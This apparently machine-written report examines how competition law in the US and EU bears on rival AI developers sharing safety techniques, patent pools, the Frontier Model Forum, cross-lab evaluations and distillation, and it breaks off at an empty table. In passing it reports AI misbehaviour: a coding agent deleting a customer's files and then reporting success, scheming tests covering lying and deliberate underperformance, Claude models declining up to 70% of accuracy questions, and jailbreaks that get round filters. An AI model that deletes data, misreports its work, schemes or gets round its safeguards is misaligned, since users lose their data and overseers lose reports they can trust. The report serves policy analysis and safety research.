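# Pooling and cross-licensing AI safety techniques among competitors under competition law

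## What rival AI developers could share, and what competition law forbids

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rival companies may agree with one another. It mainly targets cartels, which are groups of competitors that fix prices, divide up customers or hold back supply, but it also covers agreements with better motives, including agreements to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build the most capable AI systems. Each also develops safety techniques, such as training methods, misuse filters and monitoring tools, to make its systems less likely to cause harm. If one company finds a better technique, the public would usually be safer if its competitors used it too, but that generally requires an agreement between them.

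An AI developer has some reason to want an agreement to share safety techniques with its rivals, because a serious accident at one company can put customers off AI products in general and bring heavy regulation down on the whole industry. But a company that gives away its best safeguard loses a selling point, and its rivals get the benefit of work that may have taken it months. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this kind of situation a collective action problem, in which the companies might all prefer a lower level of risk but each fears falling behind if it is cautious and the others are not. They add that this fear depends on a real advantage in coming first, which is not certain in AI, since latecomers can often learn from the leader's work.

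A company can gain by withholding a safeguard even when sharing it would benefit the public more. Suppose, for illustration, that sharing a safeguard would cut a rival's chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, and that the accident would cost the sharing company $2 billion in lost business. Sharing is then worth $20 million to that company, so if the safeguard brings in $50 million as an exclusive feature, the company will keep it to itself. But if the accident would cost the public $20 billion, sharing would have been worth $200 million to everyone else. Askell and her co-authors make the general point that companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers. Their example is a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as its buyers.

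A contract can narrow this gap. Askell and colleagues think developers are more likely to cooperate when they would lose little if the other side failed to reciprocate and gain little by cheating. A binding exchange of techniques helps with both, but it is also an agreement between competitors, so competition law applies to it.

### Four things to share

The legal right that protects a piece of safety work largely decides how a company can pass it on.

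An AI developer might patent a filter that checks a model's answer as the model generates it, and cuts the answer off if it starts to give instructions for making a nerve agent. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application, and in return the owner must publish how the invention works. Rivals can therefore read how the filter works, but they need a licence, which is permission to use it, often in exchange for a fee. In a cross-licence, two or more patent owners let each other use their patents. In a patent pool, several owners license their patents together, to each other or to outsiders.

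A rival with a licence may still be unable to build a good filter. It may not know which examples the engineers trained the filter on, or how they set it to stop a poisoner without also blocking chemistry homework. Unpatented practical knowledge that a technique needs in order to work is called know-how. Trade secret law protects it against theft and breach of confidence as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, but not against a rival who works it out independently. Engineers cannot unlearn what a competitor has taught them when a licence expires, so the owner needs a contract that says who may see the material and what they may do with it. Teaching know-how also tends to require long conversations between the technical staff of rival firms, and this kind of contact worries competition lawyers.

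Developers use evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do, to judge its risks. One example is a set of several hundred questions that test whether a model would help someone grow a dangerous virus. Copyright covers the wording of the questions and the code that runs them, but not the idea of testing for that ability, so a rival may write its own version. Many evaluations also depend on secrecy, because a developer that had the answers could train its model on them. Companies can run tests for each other without revealing the answers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal evaluations on the other's publicly released models in 2025. If developers want everyone to apply the same test, they can write it into a technical standard, a common specification that products or procedures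 must meet. If nobody can follow a standard without using a certain patent, that patent is standard-essential, and standards bodies usually ask its owner to promise to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

Incident data are records of harmful or unexpected behaviour by AI systems, including near misses. A developer might want to warn others that its coding agent deleted a customer's files and then reported success, or to share the prompts a criminal group was using to get round its filters. Developers protect such facts through secrecy and contract, because patent and copyright do not cover them. Where the records contain users' conversations, privacy law also restricts what the company may hand over. The natural way to share incident data is an information exchange with rules on access and use, such as the one several leading developers run through the Frontier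 Model Forum, a nonprofit.

A patent pool can therefore cover only part of what rivals would need from each other. Felstead's list of possible cooperation also includes shared computing power, jointly built models and agreements to pause development. These are joint projects or promises about future conduct, and a promise to pause development raises much harder legal questions than sharing a safety test.

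### The American rule: Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The central American provision, dating from 1890, is the U.S. Code's *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*, which makes it a crime for companies to restrain trade between the states, or with other countries, through any contract, combination or conspiracy. The Supreme Court has long confined it to unreasonable restraints. Read literally, it would outlaw most business contracts, since any contract restrains somebody.

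A plaintiff suing under Section 1 must first show an agreement. A developer that decides alone to delay a risky model has not broken Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same for their own reasons. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat mere parallel behaviour in a concentrated industry as a conspiracy. In September 2026, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow AI development. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the complaint relies largely on the events of a single day, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. A central question will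 probably be whether such a public exchange amounts to an agreement. That question would not arise for a licence, a pool or a data-sharing contract, because each is a signed written agreement.

How a court treats those arrangements depends on which test it applies. Under the per se rule, agreements to fix prices, divide markets and, ordinarily, restrict output are illegal whatever their intent or justification. Felstead thinks that if two developers agreed on a minimum price for their safest models so that both could afford to keep funding safety research, a court could condemn the agreement as price-fixing without considering the research. It could also condemn an agreement that gave one developer business customers and the other consumers to avoid duplicating effort. However, the Supreme Court has declined to apply the rule where judges had little experience of the type of arrangement,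 or where a product could not exist unless competitors agreed on something, as sports teams must agree on the rules of the game.

Courts judge nearly everything else under the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. The plaintiff first shows substantial harm, such as higher prices or slower innovation. The defendants then offer a justification, and the plaintiff can answer that they could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way. Courts use a "quick look", which falls between the two tests, when an agreement's harm would be obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics. Most safety cooperation would probably come under the rule of reason, and Felstead expects most of it to survive.

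However, the test fits safety badly in one respect, because it counts only benefits to competition. The Supreme Court enforced that limit against a safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). A shared filter that gives customers a better product plainly qualifies. But the main reason for wanting companies to share the filter is to protect people who never bought the product from harms such as a nerve agent attack, and that benefit is much harder to count under the test.

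American law also exempts ancillary restraints from the per se rule. These are limits on competition that are reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. In the textbook case, someone selling a shop promises not to open a competing one across the street, because without that promise nobody would pay much for the business. The same reasoning would help two developers who test each other's unreleased models. Each could promise not to use its access to copy the other's work, because neither would open its systems without that promise. A further promise to launch both models on the same day would be hard to defend, since the testing can go ahead without it.

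### The European rule: Article 101

The European counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and "concerted practices" that may affect trade between member states and that have as their object or effect an appreciable restriction of competition. A concerted practice does not require a contract, only that companies knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competing. An informal understanding can count as an agreement, and companies can break the law by making an agreement even if they never carry it out. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined fourteen proposed forms of AI cooperation under Article 101 and concluded that careful structuring should prevent serious legal problems.

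The words "object or effect" roughly correspond to the two American tests. Some agreements are harmful enough by nature that the authorities need not prove any effect on the market. Hua and Belfield list price-fixing, limits on output, paying a competitor to delay a launch, and exchanging information that reduces uncertainty about what a competitor will do. The last item matters for safety work because a warning about a flaw in an unreleased model can easily reveal when the company plans to release it.

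An agreement that falls under the prohibition is still lawful if it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3):

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. It imposes only those restrictions that are indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. It does not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

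Suppose two developers teach each other how to build the nerve-agent filter and promise not to release any model without it. They bear the burden of proof, so they would have to produce evidence that the filter works and that the exchange improved it. They would also have to show that users gain more from safer products than they lose from any delay or higher price. The promise about releases is the weak point, since a regulator would ask why they could not teach each other without it. The developers would also have to show that enough competition remains, which should not be difficult for two developers among many. This becomes harder if every leading developer joins, although a safety technique does the most good when everyone adopts it. Their best answer is that they still compete on price, speed and ability, and share only the filter.

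Hua and Belfield compare Article 101(3) to the rule of reason. The two are similar, but they differ in ways that matter to companies. In the EU, even an agreement that restricts competition by its object can in theory qualify for the Article 101(3) exception, though this is difficult, whereas US law allows no such exception for per se violations. The EU also has block exemptions, regulations that make whole categories of agreement automatically valid if they meet set conditions.

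### Who can sue, and what they can win

In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil cases against an agreement, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. The maximum criminal penalties under Section 1 are a $100 million fine for a company and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual. Prosecutors reserve these penalties for price-fixing, bid-rigging and the division of markets. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents or under their own states' laws. Private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust cases.

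A private plaintiff who wins receives three times the proven loss, known as treble damages, plus legal fees. If an unlawful agreement cost ten million subscribers $20 each, the damages would be $600 million. Each participant in the agreement is liable for the whole sum, so the plaintiffs could collect all of it from one company. A class action can combine small individual losses into a claim of that size, and the subscribers who sued in September 2026 want to represent a nationwide class of paying users.

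The European Commission can fine a company that enters an anticompetitive agreement up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover and order it to end the conduct, with further daily penalties if it does not obey. The agreement is void, so a developer that had already handed over its know-how could not enforce the other side's promises. Anyone harmed by the agreement can claim damages in national courts. Hua and Belfield expect that the Commission would usually have jurisdiction even over a deal between two American developers, because the market for AI is global and the large developers have European subsidiaries.

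These rules largely explain why company lawyers are cautious even about cooperation that would probably survive a challenge. Most of the benefit of a successful safety exchange goes to the public, while a company sued over one faces years of litigation costs, the disclosure of its internal documents, and a small chance of a ruinous judgment. Felstead doubts that sharing incident reports or testing each other's models would break the law, but thinks the uncertainty deters companies anyway. One of the antitrust experts on the panel behind the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed any special exemption for AI but conceded that going without one "risks chilling procompetitive conduct due to fear of legal risk". Developers disagree about how much the law holds them back. Huamani reports that Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations,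 and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company saw no need to wait for one.

American companies also have less official guidance than they once did. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued joint guidelines that explained how they would assess collaborations between competitors and described "safety zones" that they would presume lawful. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what a replacement should cover, and named joint licensing and data sharing as possible topics. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). New guidelines would clarify the agencies' intentions, but they would not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

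## What AI developers already share with one another

The leading AI developers already share some safety information despite the legal risk. They warn each other about attacks on their models and publish some of their testing tools, and in 2025 two of them tested each other's systems. They have been more reluctant to act together on what they learn, and they disagree about whether competition law is the reason.

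### The Frontier Model Forum

The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the Forum still had six members in June 2026, when its executive director gave written evidence to a US House of Representatives committee. That evidence, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), describes the Forum as an industry-supported nonprofit with a policy against lobbying. Elon Musk's company, SpaceXAI, is the most obvious absentee. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that no start-ups or smaller companies belong, and the Chinese developers are not members either.

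In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information, after the Forum had spent about a year working out its scope with their experts and lawyers. Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards. One example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse.
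- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who may be behind an attack, how it works and what traces it leaves.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or operating without human control.

These categories mostly describe dangers, and a warning about a danger is much easier to share than the know-how for dealing with it. If Google learns that a certain prompt makes models explain how to culture a pathogen, it can send Anthropic the prompt without revealing how its own filter works. Anthropic can then test its own model and decide alone what to do. The categories also leave out many ordinary failures, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files, although other developers would probably want to know about them.

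The Frontier Model Forum describes the results favourably but in little detail. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols", so at least some of the sharing has gone beyond warnings. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, questions that both a biology student and a would-be poisoner might ask. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. Meserole adds that the Forum has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations.

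Outsiders cannot easily check how well the arrangement works. According to an online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, the full agreement is not public, so it is unclear how the Forum would enforce it, if at all. Members' public promises are also vague. Amazon's safety framework describes the Forum as an opportunity to share findings about Amazon's models, without saying which findings or when. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon 25% on sharing evaluation results with those who need them.

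### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic went further than the Forum's exchanges when they tested each other's released models in June and July 2025, an exercise that Felstead recounts. They published the results that August. Each company tested the other's models through the programming interface that customers use, but the models' developer switched off some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

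Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and compared them with its own models. It mainly looked for misalignment, a model's tendency to act against the wishes or interests of the people it is supposed to serve. It put the models through long simulated conversations, often with high stakes, to see whether they would deceive their users or help with something harmful. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, which summarizes the results, reports no egregious misalignment in any model. OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to cooperate with harmful requests.

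OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on resistance to jailbreaks, factual accuracy and scheming, which includes lying and deliberately underperforming. It found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its accuracy tests, which limited their false answers but made them less useful. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that the scheming tests used 13 scenarios that Apollo Research had designed to give a model conflicting goals. The average rate of scheming was below 25%, and the highest and lowest rates both came from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

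These figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the scenarios were deliberately extreme. The exercise is better evidence that rivals can learn something useful by testing each other's models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that there are too many ways to design such tests for one research team to explore them all. A company's own testers may also miss the same problems as the colleagues who trained the model.

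The exercise probably carried little antitrust risk. The models were already on sale, so the tests could not reveal their launch dates, and both companies published what they found. Testing models before release would be more useful, because the developer could fix a serious problem before anyone was exposed to it. But it would also show a competitor what the developer planned to release and roughly when.

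Independent evaluators can examine an unreleased model without passing the details to a competitor. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked developers to let outside teams check their safety work from inside their offices. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Anthropic's version gives the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, and that Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. However, other developers would learn only what the evaluators published, which might leave out the details they needed to fix the same fault in their own models.

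### Open tools and restricted models

Developers also publish safety tools. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free program that automates much of the testing Anthropic had done on OpenAI's models. A researcher describes a situation to explore, such as an employee asking an AI assistant to hide a safety defect. One AI model plays the employee and simulates the company's systems, while another reads the conversations and scores the tested model's behavior. Meta has offered Llama Guard, a model that screens prompts and answers for harmful content, since 2023. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which sorts content according to any written policy the user supplies.

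Publishing a tool avoids most of the legal difficulty, because a company that publishes on its own has not agreed to anything with its rivals. It also reaches the small developers that the Forum leaves out. But attackers can download the tool too. With a copy of a filter, they can try thousands of disguised requests until one gets through, without risking that the developer will notice and close their account. Open release therefore suits a testing program like Petri better than the exact filter that protects a company's main product.

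Some capabilities are too dangerous to publish but very useful to defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Meserole describes as the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop competing AI models. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Just Security reports that OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the US government's request.

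A plaintiff could argue that a coalition like Glasswing breaches Section 1. A company acting alone may generally choose its own customers, but access contracts are agreements, and some of the partners compete with Anthropic. A security firm left out of Glasswing might complain that its rivals got months of exclusive use of the best tool for finding flaws, and that the partners had agreed to exclude it. The firm would need evidence of that agreement, since Anthropic could have chosen the partners by itself. Without such an agreement, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and Anthropic would have a good argument that the coalition benefits competition as well as public safety, because the partners' customers get more secure software.

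The antitrust risk would be greater if several developers agreed to restrict access to their models. Just Security explains why they might want to. If two American companies have equally capable models and only one restricts access, a foreign competitor can copy the other's model, so the restriction achieves little unless both adopt it. But an agreement to hold back their best products could look like a restriction of output, which courts may condemn under the per se rule.

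### The distillation case

This copying is called distillation. A developer sends a large number of prompts to a stronger "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models to make cheaper versions. The leading American developers object when competitors do it to them secretly and against their terms of service. They object partly for commercial reasons, since copying lets a rival avoid much of the cost of research, and partly for safety reasons. As Meserole explains, the student gains the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the student for anyone to download, criminals can run it on their own computers without the original developer's filters and monitoring.

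In February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published information about distillation campaigns. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April, Bloomberg reported that the three American developers had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a blog post based on that reporting, describes the shared material as detection methods and information about breaches of their terms of service.

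Sharing information helps because someone copying AI models can hide the effort by spreading requests across many accounts and several companies. Suppose 500 accounts each send Anthropic a modest number of programming questions, and 500 others do the same at OpenAI. Each company may notice nothing unusual. If they compared records, they might find that both groups paid with the same cards, connected through the same servers and asked nearly the same questions in the same order. Just Security cites a list of useful clues from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The list includes account details, the networks accounts connect from, patterns of behaviour and "hashed" prompts. Hashing turns a text into a short code, so two companies can check whether they received an identical prompt without showing each other the text.

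Meserole has testified that antitrust law limited even this exchange. In remarks that Just Security quotes, he said the members had to take "a fairly conservative approach" just to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it, given existing antitrust concerns". His remarks are compatible with the April reports of unprecedented cooperation if the companies exchanged only signs of distillation, but the remarks suggest that the exchange was more cautious than those reports implied.

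The members' lawyers had some reason to treat detection and countermeasures differently. If OpenAI tells Anthropic that certain accounts look fraudulent, Anthropic can investigate and make its own decision. Useful countermeasures might require the companies to agree on whom to serve and what to sell. They might agree to refuse business from every company that resells access to their models, or to stop showing customers the reasoning behind an answer, because that reasoning is especially valuable for training a copy. The first agreement could look like a boycott and the second like a joint decision to make their products worse. Either agreement might survive a legal challenge if the companies could show that they needed it to stop the copying, but a cautious lawyer would not want the members to discuss such agreements without legal advice.

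Just Security quotes Meserole's estimate that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. It also reports that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop its Kimi K3. American developers were still warning the authorities about distillation in September 2026, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). Martindale thinks direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but that it is much harder to prevent copiers from buying other people's conversations with the models. Closing suspicious accounts would not solve that, because the people who held the conversations may be ordinary customers. Nobody can say how much of their lead the companies would have kept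 if they had felt free to discuss countermeasures with one another.

### Is fear of antitrust law the main obstacle?

An article in Just Security calls antitrust fear "a central factor" in the lack of cooperation. It reports that employees of leading developers often say so in off-the-record meetings, and it cites a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI expected cautious company lawyers to block almost any significant contact between ordinary staff at rival firms. The article also describes how the law can stop an exchange that would probably be legal. An engineer who discovers a new jailbreak may want to call a counterpart at another company the same afternoon. Whether the call is legal depends on the facts, so a lawyer has to review the plan, and a busy engineer may decide that the call is not worth the trouble. Similarly, the Justice Department and the FTC found in 2014 that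 some companies hesitated to share information about cybersecurity threats because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law.

Many of the people who make this argument have something to gain from it. The Just Security article discloses that its writers developed a legislative proposal on the subject and gave input on the bill they defend, the CATS Act, which would exempt some AI security cooperation from antitrust law. Large developers might welcome an exemption for reasons unrelated to safety. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Neither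 is a neutral judge, since Ferguson enforces antitrust law and Gomez competes with the companies he criticises. But their criticisms are a reason to look at what the companies do as well as what they say about the law.

Antitrust law has not stopped the companies from working together. The Forum's members signed their agreement in March 2025, three months after the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they have since exchanged jailbreaks under it. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and pointed out that airlines already help each other on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid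 Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also argues that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

The companies also keep secrets that antitrust law would let them publish. Anthropic and OpenAI could each describe exactly how they train the filters on their main products without speaking to a competitor. They publish research about such filters but generally withhold the details that would let someone copy or defeat them. Fear of an antitrust suit cannot explain this secrecy. Some of it protects the public, since a full description would help attackers, but a good filter is also a selling point. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name competition and the profit motive among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and note that OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to sell shares to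 the public. Even Just Security accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

Developers that share incident data may worry about other lawsuits at least as much as antitrust claims. Suppose a developer tells its competitors in March that its medical chatbot has been giving dangerous advice, and a patient is injured in May. The patient's lawyers could demand the March warning and use it to show that the company knew about the danger. Developers may also worry that reports they give the government will become public, and Meserole asked for clearer rules about when that could happen. He also asked for guidance on export control law, which can restrict the sharing of sensitive technical information with foreigners. In an issue brief on sharing and reporting incidents, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections that would "enable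 and incentivize" responsible sharing. The call for incentives suggests that some companies are reluctant to share even where the law allows it.

A warning can also reveal a company's progress. If a developer reports that its unreleased model can plan a cyberattack on a power grid, its rivals learn that such a model exists and roughly how capable it is, and they might speed up their own work in response. This makes it difficult for the developer to report capabilities of concern, because the earliest warning would be the most useful but would also reveal the most.

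Distillation is the best evidence that fear of antitrust law deters cooperation by itself, because most of these other explanations do not apply to it. All the leading American developers lose when a competitor copies their models, so rivalry gives them little reason to refuse help. Sharing a list of fraudulent accounts does not reveal much about a company's next model or expose the company to claims from injured customers. Yet the Forum's members avoided discussing countermeasures, and Meserole gave antitrust as the reason. The law therefore seems to be a serious obstacle when developers want to act together, but commercial interest and other legal risks probably explain more of their reluctance to share techniques and incident records.

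The subscribers' lawsuit over the alleged slowdown agreement may make the companies more cautious. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. They also cite Lehane's statement that the three companies were already working together. Even if the case fails, company lawyers now have a reason to advise executives against publicly discussing safety cooperation or asking whether it is legal.

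## How a patent pool works and the conditions competition agencies set

Rivals have much clearer guidance on sharing patents than on discussing safety in private. American courts have ruled on patent pools for more than a century, and since 1997 the Justice Department has published letters explaining why it did not plan to challenge particular pools. Most of those pools covered consumer electronics or mobile phones, where one product can use hundreds of patents owned by different companies.

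### From patent to royalty payment

The company Avanci runs a pool of patents on technology connecting cars to mobile networks. In July 2020 the Justice Department cleared its plan to add 5G. The clearance letter by Delrahim (2020), then head of the department's antitrust division, describes how the pool would work.

A patent owner that joins Avanci submits its patents and pays for a review. Avanci sends them to an outside examiner who has no ties to the owner and earns the same fee whatever the result. The examiner decides whether a patent is essential to the mobile standard but does not check whether it is valid, so a carmaker may still challenge it in court. An owner needs at least one essential patent to stay in the pool.

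Avanci, which has no patents of its own, then offers every carmaker the same licence to the whole collection. At the time of the letter, it charged a flat $15 per 4G-connected car and $9 for 3G, and it promised not to raise the price as more patents came in. Its 4G pool had 38 patent owners, so one contract could replace 38 negotiations, though a carmaker would still have to deal separately with owners outside the pool. Delrahim cited an estimate that the 5G pool would hold about 43% of the patents that owners had declared essential.

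Avanci divides the income among patent owners according to the points they earn. An owner can earn up to 150 points for patents that pass the review, a cap that leaves a meaningful share for small owners. Owners earn further points for their licensing income elsewhere, their technical contributions to the mobile standards and their help in enforcing the patents.

Other pools pay members according to the number of patents they contribute. MPEG LA did this for MPEG-2, a standard for compressing digital video. This method is easy to administer, but a minor patent earns as much as a major one. Delrahim cited research finding that companies that had contributed heavily to a standard were less likely to join such pools. The price of a pool licence can also fall a lot over time. Via LA's *MPEG-2* lists a royalty on each consumer product of $6 before 2002, $2.50 from 2002 and 35 cents since 2018.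 The only MPEG-2 patents still in force are Malaysian.

### Why a pool can lower prices or raise them

Two patents are complements if a manufacturer needs both of them, and substitutes if either one is enough. Pooling complements usually lowers royalties, while pooling substitutes raises them. To see why, suppose two companies each own one patent and licensing costs them nothing. Manufacturers make Q = 120 − P units of a product when royalties total P dollars per unit.

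If the patents are complements and the owners act separately, the first owner charges *a* and the second charges *b*. The first earns *a*(120 − *a* − *b*), which is highest when *a* = (120 − *b*)/2. The second owner's best royalty follows the same formula, so both owners are charging their best royalty only when each charges $40. Manufacturers then pay $80 a unit and make 40 units, and each owner earns $1,600.

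A pool would instead choose the single royalty that makes P(120 − P) as large as possible, which is $60. Manufacturers pay less and make 60 units, and each owner earns $1,800. Both sides gain because owners who act separately ignore how raising their own royalty reduces the other's sales. If both started at $30, one could raise its royalty to $45 and increase its income from $1,800 to $2,025. But the other owner's income would fall from $1,800 to $1,350, and it would then want to raise its royalty too.

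If the patents are substitutes, manufacturers take whichever licence is cheaper. The owners undercut each other until the royalty is close to zero, and manufacturers make almost 120 units. A pool ends this competition. It charges $60, just as a pool of complements would, and manufacturers make about half as many units as they would without the pool.

The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out the result for complements in 1838, using the example of copper and zinc, which brass makers need together. Carl Shapiro applied it to patents in *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (2001).

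The owners in the example only sell licences, but AI developers would also compete with the companies that license from their pool, and might want a high royalty to raise those companies' costs. Gallini (2012), in *Promoting Competition by Coordinating Prices*, studied pools whose members compete with their own licensees. She showed that such a pool still helps competition if the members' products and the licensed products are strategic complements. When sellers compete on price, this means that if one cuts its price, the other does best to cut its price too.

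### Letting owners compete with their own pool

Two patents can be hard to classify as complements or substitutes, and many are partly both. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, in *Efficient Patent Pools* (2004), found that leaving each owner free to license its own patent outside the pool screens out harmful pools without classifying the patents first.

In the example with substitutes, each owner receives $1,800 from the pool. If one of them offers its own patent separately at $59, every manufacturer takes the cheaper licence and that owner earns almost $3,600. The other owner has the same incentive, so the pool's price collapses.

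If the patents are complements, a manufacturer cannot use a licence to one without a licence to the other. Suppose the second owner offers its patent separately for $40. The first owner would have to charge less than $20 for its own patent to bring the total below the pool's price of $60. It would then earn about $1,200 instead of $1,800, so it has no reason to undercut the pool. Freedom to license separately therefore breaks up the harmful pool without damaging the useful one.

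The European Commission does not trust this test when the patents are substitutes. In guidelines adopted in April 2026, it argues that the owners would have little incentive to undercut a pool that lets them use their market power jointly. The numbers give that view some support. If manufacturers pay royalties every year, an owner that undercuts the pool gets almost $3,600 in the first year and very little afterwards, while an owner that doesn't gets $1,800 every year. Undercutting pays only if the pool would otherwise have lasted less than about two years. The Commission's objection is strongest where a few owners can easily watch each other's prices, as the leading AI developers probably could. But since separate licensing does not harm a good pool, there is little reason to leave it out.

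### Pools that broke the law

In *Standard Sanitary Manufacturing Co. v. United States* (1912), the Supreme Court ruled that patents do not excuse a cartel. Companies that made about 85% of the country's enamelled bathtubs and sinks had taken licences to the same enamelling patents. The licences fixed their prices, and wholesalers who bought from them had to promise not to buy from anyone outside the group. The Court held that the arrangement violated the Sherman Act, rejecting the companies' argument that a patent owner may license on whatever terms it likes.

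*Hartford-Empire Co. v. United States* (1945) concerned a pool of more than 600 patents on glassmaking machinery. By 1938, manufacturers made 94% of American glass containers on machines licensed under those patents. The pool's members used their control of the machines to decide which companies could make which kinds of glassware, and limited how much some companies could produce. The Court again found a violation. The lower court had ordered the owners to license the patents for free, but the Court let them keep charging reasonable royalties.

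The Federal Trade Commission's 1998 case against Summit Technology and VISX is closer to the situation of rival AI developers. These were the only two companies with federal approval to sell lasers for photorefractive keratectomy, which corrects eyesight by reshaping the cornea. They put their patents into a pool and gave up the right to license them separately, and each could veto any licence to an outsider. *Cross Licensing and Patent Pools*, a chapter of a 2007 report by the Department of Justice and the FTC, recounts that the pool granted no outside licences in six years.

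Each company also had to pay the pool $250 every time a doctor used one of its lasers. Neither would charge a doctor less than the fee it owed, so the fee set a minimum price, and both companies charged exactly $250. They argued that the pool had saved them from suing each other over patents that might block both their products. The FTC replied that they could have avoided those lawsuits with a simple cross-licence that did not fix prices or keep others out. The companies settled, so no court ruled on their defence. They dissolved the pool and licensed the pooled patents to each other without royalties.

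### The conditions in the Justice Department's letters

Companies that want to know in advance whether the Justice Department would challenge a plan can ask for a business review letter. Five of these letters, from 1997 to 2020, largely define what makes a patent pool acceptable. The department compared the first four arrangements in a 2007 report, and the fifth letter, written by Delrahim in 2020, gives the same details for Avanci.

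| Arrangement | Patents that count as essential | Who grants the licences | How the owners divide royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
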